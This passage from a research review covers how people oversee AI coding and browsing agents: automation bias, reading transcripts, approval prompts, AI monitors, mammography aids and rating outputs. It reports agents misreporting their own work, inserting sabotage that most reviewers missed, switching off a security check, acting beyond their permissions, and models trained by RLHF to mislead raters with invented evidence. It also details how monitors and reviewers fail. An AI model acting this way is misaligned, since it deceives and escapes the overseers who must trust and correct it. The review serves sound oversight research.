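Still, some participants may have stopped searching early because of an automated result. One ran the test cases and the compulsory checks and, when both passed, assumed the code was correct. Another copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle the edge cases. Both are examples of automation bias, even if neither participant saw contrary evidence. Every silent defect came with passing checks, so the experiment can't show how much harder people would have searched without those passing results.

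The count of 34 may also include cases where someone read the faulty line but missed the mistake. The code was on the screen, and a careful reader could find the defect without running anything. The logs would not show this reading, so the person would appear never to have produced the evidence. The eye-tracking data did not help identify such cases, because general patterns of eye movement did not reliably distinguish the defects people fixed from those they missed.

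More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Skilled programmers may be better at guessing what could go wrong, in which case poor sampling is partly due to a lack of knowledge. Effort probably mattered too, since one participant admitted to checking less because the tasks felt low-stakes.

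The difficulty of the defects varied even more. Participants fixed the refund defect nine times out of 12, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Nobody wrote the functions without an agent, and people might make the same mistakes in their own code. The study therefore shows that people often miss an agent's silent defects, but it doesn't show that the agent made them worse at finding defects.

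### After a visible failure

Learning about their mistakes seems to have helped participants. After the first three functions, they were shown how their code had done. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely to add extra checks, but they tested the task's particular requirements more often (in 63% of tasks, up from 50%). They also recognized defects more often when they had produced evidence of them (in 19 of 20 tasks, up from 11 of 15).

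Every participant got the feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. One participant who expected to pass all three tasks but failed one began to suspect that the questions contained traps. That suspicion is useful in an experiment but unlikely to last in an ordinary job, where most of the work has no planted defects.

A visible failure had a less consistent effect. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible defect in the same round and 40% of those that came after it. The comparison is imperfect because by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first.

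The timing of the failure may matter more. When the silent defect came in the task right after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). If this result holds up, a single success was enough to cancel the effect of seeing a failure.

But the 9% comes from only six people. The published figures are also inconsistent by one case. A 40% rate would mean 14 defects were fixed after a visible failure, but the two groups add up to 13. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

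The result is also hard to reconcile with the AutoCAMS experiments, in which students who saw the aid fail early were still checking carefully after 20 correct diagnoses. The kind of failure may explain the difference. The AutoCAMS students had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis, the same kind of error they later had to catch. In the coding study, people who saw a visible defect mainly learned that failing checks signal a problem, which didn't help them when the checks passed.

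### Watching an agent while it works

Developers seem to do little live watching of agents, unlike the participants in the early complacency experiments. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Most never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning while it ran, and those who did only glanced at it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long.

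The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so waiting for the result was easy. Stepping in midway also had limited value. One developer found that once an agent had gone off track, it would not recover when given the right information, and it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Whether it is complacent to leave an agent unwatched depends on what a person could catch only while it is running. A bad edit to a file will still be there when the agent finishes, so a developer who reviews it then loses little by not watching. If the agent erases a live database, a later review comes too late to prevent it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people need to assess an agent's actions as they happen, because reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch errors. This argument is strongest for irreversible actions and weaker for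 code that waits in a separate copy until someone approves it.

People who leave an agent running tend to turn to something else. One user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Perhaps more often, people turn to another agent.

### Supervising several agents at once

For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers who regularly run several coding agents in parallel. Eight usually ran three at a time. All 14 found that coordinating and monitoring the agents took real effort. They forgot what they had told an agent by the time they got back to its window. The events they missed most often were errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate response. One participant would return to a session and find it stuck, and another missed alerts when absorbed in a different session.

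This resembles the flight simulations, in which competing tasks made people monitor worse. But the interviewees described fairly obvious events. An agent that is waiting for an answer stops working, and missing this mainly causes delay. Someone who overlooks a stalled agent is even less likely to notice an agent switching off a security check, although interviews can't show how often people miss faults they never discovered.

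Agents' speed makes the problem worse. According to figures that Long and colleagues collected, coding agents generate about 34 to 47 tokens (pieces of words) per second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. One agent therefore writes six to nine times faster than its overseer can read, and three agents together write about 19 to 26 times faster. Even a diligent overseer can't read all of that live and has to choose what to look at, so failing to read everything is not complacency.

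Long and colleagues built a tool to help with that choice. It plans which tasks can run together, keeps a log of each session and displays a dashboard that highlights agents needing attention. In an experiment, 16 developers did matched sets of short coding tasks with and without the tool. With it, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate, supervised one more agent on average at the busiest moment and reported less effort in keeping track. However, they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

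That mixed result is a reason for caution. A developer who finishes 63% more tasks in the same time spends 39% less time on each one. Developers can still review each task as carefully as before if the tool saves only the time they used to spend hunting through windows. But if it also leads them to take on more agents than they can review, they will keep up with the agents' progress while checking less of their work. Long and colleagues similarly conclude that making agents easier to monitor does not by itself make their work easier to verify.

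### Reading a transcript afterwards

The length of transcripts limits how much people can review, even though they can in principle take as long as they like once a run has finished. Long and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic of about 3,200 words for a single user task, which takes more than 13 minutes to read at an average speed. A developer who assigns 30 such tasks a day would need nearly seven hours just to read the transcripts.

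Agents can now work for hours or days, and their overseers cannot read every step of such long runs. Many deployed systems avoid this problem by keeping runs short enough to read in full. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied what people miss in such records. Their agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser. Its display lists every action with an explanation, summarizes groups of actions, and keeps screenshots. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent at any time.

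Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 ended with a wrong result. The task with the most errors was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

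The participants complained that the record was long and repetitive, and one found it hard to go back to a step they had missed. They coped by checking selectively. Four focused on the final result, and four looked further only if something in the output seemed unlikely. That strategy catches errors that make the answer look odd, but it can miss an estimated ticket price, which looks just like a real one.

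Some participants did notice warning signs but carried on. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway. That could be discounting, but it may also have been a sensible decision not to spend more time on tickets for a fictional family.

Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with coding agents and 94% failed to detect sabotage that the agent had inserted. The researchers attributed most of the failures (67%) to minimal code review, 22% to plausible cover stories and 11% to trust from routine use. These categories overlap in practice, because someone who trusts an agent or believes its story has less reason to review the code.

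### Do better displays help people find errors?

If long transcripts make people miss errors, shorter ones might help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three kinds of summary in a second study, again with 12 people. A flowchart showed the agent's steps as linked boxes. A "citation" summary explained the answer briefly, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions, such as that the family was not bringing guests.

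Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citation summary and 65% with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, about 525 seconds per answer compared with 390 for each of the others. These differences are only suggestive, because each summary was tested on different tasks with only two wrong answers, so one set of tasks may have been easier.

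Six of the 12 participants explained at least one mistake by saying that the agent's process had seemed reasonable or logical. They had judged the plan, but the error was in how the agent carried it out. The engineer's agent also had a reasonable plan, and a summary of that plan would leave out step 212.

For a third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full transcript and linked each requirement to the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose only from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgments) to 77.1% (37 of 48).

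The small gain of two extra correct judgments came from accepting right answers that people had rejected with the original display. Participants did not catch more errors. The reported averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

With the new display, participants who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds, compared with 271 before. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was also higher, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 before.

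The green check marks beside each requirement may have contributed. The researchers made the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a check mark. The check marks turned the checklist from a navigation aid into a decision aid. Readers can still find the mistake by following the check mark to the evidence, but if they only count check marks, they are relying on the agent's judgment of its own work.

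The size of the effect on confidence is very uncertain because there were just 11 misses on each side. Participants could search the web freely, and many redid parts of the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the displays. Some doubted they would do this in everyday use.

A better display can still help people find information in agents' transcripts. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered questions about transcripts using the paper's new interface and an existing dashboard. With the new interface, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and answered 93% correctly instead of 80%, though part of the difference in accuracy comes from a single score of 50% with the existing dashboard.

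Participants answered questions such as how the agent had divided its time and which files it had produced, and they got guidance on where to look. Someone reviewing the payment upgrade would first have to think of a question like "What happened to the security check at step 212?" Zhao and colleagues' result suggests that a good display helps people who already know what they want to find. In the coding study, most misses came earlier, when people failed to work out what to test.

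### When a summary becomes the answer

Many developers don't review an agent's work directly. Those whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed assumed that the agent's plan accurately described what it had done, that passing tests proved the code correct, and that a quick look at the closing summary would reveal problems. One developer compared the agent's reasoning with its reported changes and concluded that it had done the right thing "based on what it said". That comparison checks only whether the agent's account is consistent, because both the reasoning and the reported changes come from the agent.

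Another developer, by contrast, read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on knowing exactly how the code worked. Several others checked prototypes loosely and reserved careful review for software that other systems depended on. This division of effort matches the checking rule.

When reviewers start from a transcript's closing summary and open the steps only if something in the summary looks wrong, they are doing much the same job as a rater judging a single answer. They see a finished claim, such as "the upgrade is complete and all tests pass", and any evidence against it is somewhere else. The length of the transcript then matters little, because they are not going to read it.

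If the summary doesn't mention the security check, the engineer makes an omission error by accepting the work. If it falsely states that all security checks are still on, accepting the work is a commission error. The engineer could avoid either mistake by looking at step 212. The false assurance is worse than the omission because it may persuade even an engineer who had thought to ask whether the checks were on.

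Agents' false reports about their own work are among the failures that users complain about most. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent hadn't done what its user expected. The model identified 6,623 such failures, and in 10.3% of them the agent misreported what it had done. One user found that an agent hadn't changed one of 15 files, though it had reported doing so. The 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often agents' reports are false. Users can also complain only about the false reports they discover.

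In a follow-up survey by Mittal and colleagues, 73 experienced users rated descriptions of different failures and considered the most severe kinds the hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure also rated it as easier to notice than people who merely thought it plausible did. Experience may teach people what to look for, or people may be more likely to know they have experienced a failure when it is easy to see. The survey measured opinions about noticing failures rather than testing whether people notice them, but its results fit the coding study, in which confidence was a poor indicator of whether someone had caught the defect.

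Readers who lack the relevant knowledge have little choice but to accept the agent's account. One developer in the interviews had to trust the model when it used an unfamiliar software library. Another shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that they "looked legit". Reviewing every line was not a strong check for someone so new to the language. Some developers gave two agents the same task and felt safer if the results agreed, but this helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

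The evidence on summaries is still indirect. In all three of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, everyone could see the agent's final answer, and in the coding study everyone could see the agent's messages and whether the checks had passed. None of these experiments measured how much more people would have checked without this information. The third display study comes closest. It added a checklist of verdicts to the same kind of transcript, and people then accepted wrong answers with more confidence but no more often. This suggests that a favorable summary can make people feel they have checked enough even when it doesn't change their decisions. In a real job, where nobody requires them to judge every answer, that feeling could also lead them to stop opening transcripts.

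## What fails when people act only on approval prompts and alerts?

A developer who reads no transcripts can still oversee an agent by answering its approval prompts or by waiting for an AI monitor to raise an alert. In both cases, the system determines when the person looks. The person makes one decision at each prompt and doesn't watch what the agent does without one.

Both complacency and automation bias can occur when people act only on approval prompts and alerts. Someone who approves a harmful command may have clicked without reading it, which is complacency, or read it and assumed that the agent had a good reason for it, which is automation bias. A harmful action may also raise no prompt. For example, the engineer's agent might ask before installing a package but not before editing the file that controls the security check.

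Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permissions for AI agents and surveyed another 115. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions already allowed.

### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 62% of users have at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts off.

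People let agents run without approval prompts more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of its usage data from early 2026. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also concludes that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing.

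That reading is plausible but generous. Someone asked to approve every step can stop the agent by refusing, so they have little need to interrupt it. Some of the rise in interruptions may simply replace refusals. The usual reasons for interrupting also had little to do with danger. In 32% of cases, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If an agent quickly and smoothly deletes the wrong database, its user has none of these reasons to step in. The study also compares different people, and those who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

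### Why a high approval rate proves little

If one command in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of commands. A 97% approval rate could therefore come from careful reviewers with a good agent or from reviewers who approve without looking.

Automated reviewers also approve nearly everything. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, close to the 3% of prompts that Claude Code users reject. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Anthropic's classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. These systems review different mixtures of actions, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a high approval rate alone doesn't show that human reviewers are careless.

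According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they don't approve everything. This suggests that they pay more attention to plans than to commands, but people can also reject a plan because they would rather do the work another way. They seldom have such preferences about a command that lists files.

People's accounts of their own habits are more informative. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 20.6% said they approved requests by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring after many similar requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 agent users, only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

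Yet 76.6% of the respondents to the larger survey said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Dividing effort this way follows the checking rule, but it works only if people can recognize a risky request at a glance, which current prompts often make difficult. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

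*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. One such prompt asked for permission to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. A person who reads that whole prompt and approves it is neither complacent nor biased, unless they could reasonably have opened the script.

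### Manual review against a classifier

Anthropic tested people's approvals more directly before it made "auto mode" the default for most of its subscribers in August 2026. In this mode, a classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.)

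The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), and the classifier blocked it in 937 (89.0%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers refused six of the 116 that the classifier allowed, so if they had served as a backup and behaved the same way, the share of commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, in which repeated prompts lose their effect. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so the drop may overstate how much any one person's attention declined.

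Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It sells the agent, it built the classifier, and it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The design also favored the classifier in two ways. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command, and the commands were the obviously dangerous kind that the classifier is built to block. The published comparison omits how many safe commands the testers and the classifier each refused.

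The classifier did less well on real cases. Anthropic had earlier collected 52 actions in which its agent went beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed about nine of them (17%). Some of these cases were collected only because an employee had refused the action, so people do sometimes catch such actions when working on their own projects. Anthropic said the classifier does not replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, which it still advises users to do.

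It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the percentages depend on what triggers a flag. If a blocked attempt can trigger one, auto mode will have many flagged sessions in which nothing bad happened.

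Even with these reservations, 13.6% is a very low catch rate for a clearly dangerous command. The independent developer Simon Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant approvals, but notes that it still let 11% of the commands through. The study doesn't show which failure caused the testers' errors. The evidence was on the screen, so most of them probably didn't read it. But the study didn't test what they remembered seeing, so we can't rule out that some read the command and trusted the agent.

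### Fewer prompts or better ones

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found no sign that people are less likely to approve harmful actions when they see fewer prompts. Fewer prompts should help if people approve these actions because they see too many. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task.

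People who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40% of the seven that were out of scope. In another group, a model let eight of the necessary actions through and referred the other ten actions to people, who approved 46% of the seven out-of-scope ones. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask me", and then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions referred to them.

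Perhaps setting a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. But Yan added some participants to that group after random assignment had ended, and 18 prompts may be too few to cause fatigue. Some of the approvals may also have been reasonable. For example, nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task had not requested but a traveler might welcome. The people who saw every prompt did distinguish between actions, approving 94% of the necessary ones and only 40% of the others.

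Better prompts look more promising. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains what the user said not to send.

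Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt. The most detailed prompt quoted the user's original restriction, listed the exact action, and stated its consequence in plain words, with links to the earlier steps that supported the statement. It did not indicate whether the action broke that restriction.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
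| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. With only a short description, even an attentive reviewer lacked the evidence to reject many of the unsafe requests, so the 55% is largely due to the inadequate prompt. The last two rows contain the same facts, and the difference between them is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, it was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

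Better prompts also take about twice as long to read as a short description. At the median times, 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes instead of 27. People who already click through short prompts may not read longer ones. The volunteers judged only 12 requests, half of them bad, so the study can't show how people respond after months of harmless ones.

The consequence view also gives people something new to trust, because in a real product a monitor would have to work out the consequence. The monitor Hossain and colleagues built detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test. When such a monitor misses a violation, the person may see a reassuring statement about a harmful action.

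### Computer prompts on mammograms

As classifiers take over routine approvals, human oversight increasingly consists of responding to alerts and assuming that nothing is wrong when there are none. Researchers have studied this arrangement for longer in radiology than in software. Computer-aided detection marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the person reading it decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

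In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 trained readers 60 cases marked by a computer aid. Thirty of the cases were cancers. They chose the cases so that the aid missed 20 of the cancers, either by marking nothing or by marking only the wrong places. Another 19 readers later judged the same cases without the aid. The percentages below are the share of correct decisions.

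| Type of case | With the aid | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, wrongly marked | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, unmarked | 94% | 88% |

The aid seems to have done the most harm when it left a cancer unmarked. Some of the cancers were probably invisible on the images, but even excluding those, readers with the aid recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

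The 25-point gap still overstates the effect of the aid leaving a cancer unmarked. Readers with the aid recalled fewer women in every row, including women whose cancers it had marked correctly. Their odds of recalling a woman were roughly half those of readers without the aid in four of the five rows, and about a third in the row for unmarked cancers. Much of the gap could therefore come from a general reluctance to recall, with an additional effect when the aid missed a cancer. The researchers had not assigned readers to the groups at random, so the readers with the aid may have been more cautious about recalls to begin with.

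Alberdi and colleagues couldn't tell whether readers had searched unmarked images less thoroughly or had noticed suspicious spots and taken the missing mark as reassurance. The result could therefore reflect complacency, automation bias or both. A later study, *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, supports the idea that wrong cues can affect judgment as well as search. In one of its experiments, people who had found a cancer were more likely to call it benign when the computer's cue was wrong, but not all of the same laboratory's other experiments showed this.

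The readers had reason to trust the aid when it marked nothing. All 20 had used it in an earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases contained only one or two cancers that the aid left unmarked. This set contained nine, and nobody told them. Of the ten who filled in a questionnaire afterward, four thought the aid had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. They had no feedback that could have corrected this impression.

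The evidence that false marks do harm is weaker. In the 2004 comparison, readers with the aid did slightly better on healthy cases that it had wrongly marked. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* found that readers recalled healthy women more often when the computer had marked their images, especially with large marks. But tissue that looks suspicious to a computer may also look suspicious to a person, so the marks may not have caused the recalls. *The message matters*, which also reviews laboratory studies, concludes that false marks do increase false alarms.

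In another study, *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, radiologists took the system's false-alarm rate into account when it reported cancer but not when it reported none. That is roughly sensible, because when cancer is rare, the false-alarm rate affects the probability of cancer much more after a positive result than after a negative one.

### When the aid helps overall

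A Swedish trial found that AI support improved breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to the standard reading by two radiologists. The AI marked suspicious areas and gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

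Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women correctly got a negative result. Earlier results from the trial showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading work (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, 2026). Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could be due to chance.

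These results are compatible with the 2004 study, because the trial measured how well people and AI did together across all cases, while Alberdi and colleagues deliberately used many cases that the aid got wrong. An aid can make people worse at finding what it misses and still help overall, if it misses little. Suppose an AI marks 90 of 100 cancers. Readers find 75% of those 90 without the marks and 85% with them. The marks also make readers less careful elsewhere, so the share they find of the other ten falls from 60% to 40%. The total still rises from 73.5 to 80.5. These numbers are invented to give totals close to the trial's, and the trial did not report how readers did on cancers that the AI missed.

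The trial used the AI both to mark images and to select which cases got a second reader, so the improvement may come as much from better use of radiologists' time as from the marks. This is encouraging for AI monitors, which can also direct an overseer's limited attention to the riskiest work.

### Adding an AI monitor

Adding an AI monitor can replace one failure with another, because people may rely too much on the absence of flags or comply too readily with the flags it raises.

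The monitor in the earlier example flags eight of ten faulty transcripts and 40 of the 990 harmless ones. Without it, an overseer might skim all 1,000 transcripts and catch four faults. With it, the overseer reads only the 48 flagged transcripts, but reads them carefully and catches seven faults. That is three more than before, although the overseer can no longer catch the two faults the monitor missed. If the monitor flagged only four of the ten faulty transcripts, the same overseer would catch three or four faults, and the monitor would be no help. If the overseer also mistook a quarter of the false alarms for real faults, ten sound pieces of work would be stopped needlessly.

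Overseers may not know how much they can conclude from the absence of an alert. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four language models 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated life-threatening finding. When asked to report everything significant, the models mentioned the dangerous finding nearly every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it in 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. The study did not test monitors of other AI systems, but a monitor instructed to look for data leaks might similarly fail to report a disabled security check. Its overseer could then take a report of no data leaks to mean that nothing was wrong.

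AI monitors can also defer to other tools. In *Trusting the Tool*, language models audited pairs of C or C++ functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw fixed. The models also received notes in the style of a code-analysis program. Some notes contained a false claim that a safety check was present, and others contained a false claim that one was missing. The study covered 916 pairs, 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

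False assurances reduced the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often. A likely reason is that an alarm about a missing check prompts the model to look for the check and find it in the code, while an assurance gives it no reason to look. Telling the models to be skeptical did not reliably help. Verifying each note in a separate step raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model, but the gain for another was half as large and not statistically significant.

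This resembles the mammography results, in which the aid did more damage by failing to mark cancers than by marking healthy tissue. A false mark also gives the reader a specific place to examine. False alarms are harder to resist when checking takes time or when ignoring a real alarm could be disastrous, as with the pilots who all shut down an engine after a false fire warning.

When reviewers defer to earlier results, two layers of review may provide less than two independent checks. If a code-analysis tool wrongly reports that a payment system is safe, an AI monitor may accept the report and raise no flag, and the engineer may take the lack of a flag as confirmation. People's approvals can also mislead the monitor. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved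 a similar action earlier. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a considered preference. A monitor can therefore mistake an approval that someone clicked without reading for consent to the next action.

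## What fails when people rate or judge AI outputs?

The rater of the tax answer agreed with an automated grader, but many raters of AI outputs don't see a grader's verdict. For them, something else serves as the automated recommendation, and it varies by task.

| Rating task | What acts as the recommendation |
| --- | --- |
| One answer, shown alone | The answer itself, since it presents its content as correct |
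| Two answers, one to choose | Each answer, but nothing favors either except its content, style and position |
| An answer with a verdict or suggested label | The verdict or label |
| An answer with a critique or explanation | The claims in the critique, and any verdict they imply |

Automation bias is hardest to measure when raters see only an AI's answer, without an automated grader's verdict. Researchers can hide a verdict from half of the raters and compare the two groups' ratings, but they can't hide the answer, because raters have to judge it even though it might mislead them. Instead, researchers have to compare how people judge right and wrong answers, or change how the answers are written.

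### Judging an answer alone

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports the first kind of comparison, made with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a function's result breaks a stated rule. Each participant saw ten functions, each with a description and an assertion written by a language model, and said whether the assertion was right. They accepted 74% of the right assertions but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

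Part of the gap comes from a general tendency to answer "right". Without that tendency, but with the same ability to tell right assertions from wrong ones, the programmers would have judged about 62% of each correctly, and so still missed nearly four in ten of the wrong ones.

Participants had everything they needed on the screen, so their errors didn't come from failing to open the evidence. But a wrong assertion may look fine until the reader thinks of an input that makes it fail. One function returned the elements that two lists had in common, and its wrong assertion failed only if the first list contained a duplicate. 10% of participants recognized that this assertion was wrong, while 92% recognized that the right assertion for the same function was correct.

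Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten other programmers to think aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion wrong, the programmers worked through a counterexample, and in 14 of those 18 they did so to confirm a doubt they already had. People who never became suspicious had little reason to look for a counterexample. In the main experiment, participants also spent less time on wrong assertions they accepted (97 seconds on average) than on those they caught (123 seconds). Similarly, in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, most people who missed a defect had never run a test that could reveal it.

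It is less clear that the programmers were deferring to AI, because the experiment included no assertions written by people. Results also varied a great deal between assertions. For a function about matching parentheses, participants tended to reject the assertions rather than defer to them, catching the wrong one 82% of the time and accepting the right one only 18% of the time.

### Answers trained to win approval

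Raters' weaknesses can affect the answers they later have to judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects people's ratings, trains a "reward model" to predict them, and then trains a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, the language model may learn to give that kind of answer more often.

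Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on two small language models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Raters judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which. The training barely improved correctness, but raters approved the later outputs more often.

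| | Questions, reward from ratings of similar answers | Questions, reward from general preferences | Programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

Most raters could not have properly verified the answers to the questions. They had three minutes and a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which would take about 16 minutes to read at the speed Long and colleagues used for an average adult. Even before the training, their judgments were barely better than chance. With so little time, they had to rely heavily on the model's arguments, which after training more often used selective or invented evidence and subtle fallacies. This reliance was not complacency, because the time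 limit ruled out adequate checking.

The raters of programs had ten minutes, could run the code, and typically wrote two or three simple tests. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model then wrote more programs that passed the raters' tests but failed others. This result was partly built in, because the reward was designed to imitate the raters' habits, but it still shows how a predictable gap in checking can turn into a systematic error. A rater who always tries the same easy cases may check as well as before but catch fewer defects, because more of them now occur in cases the rater doesn't test.

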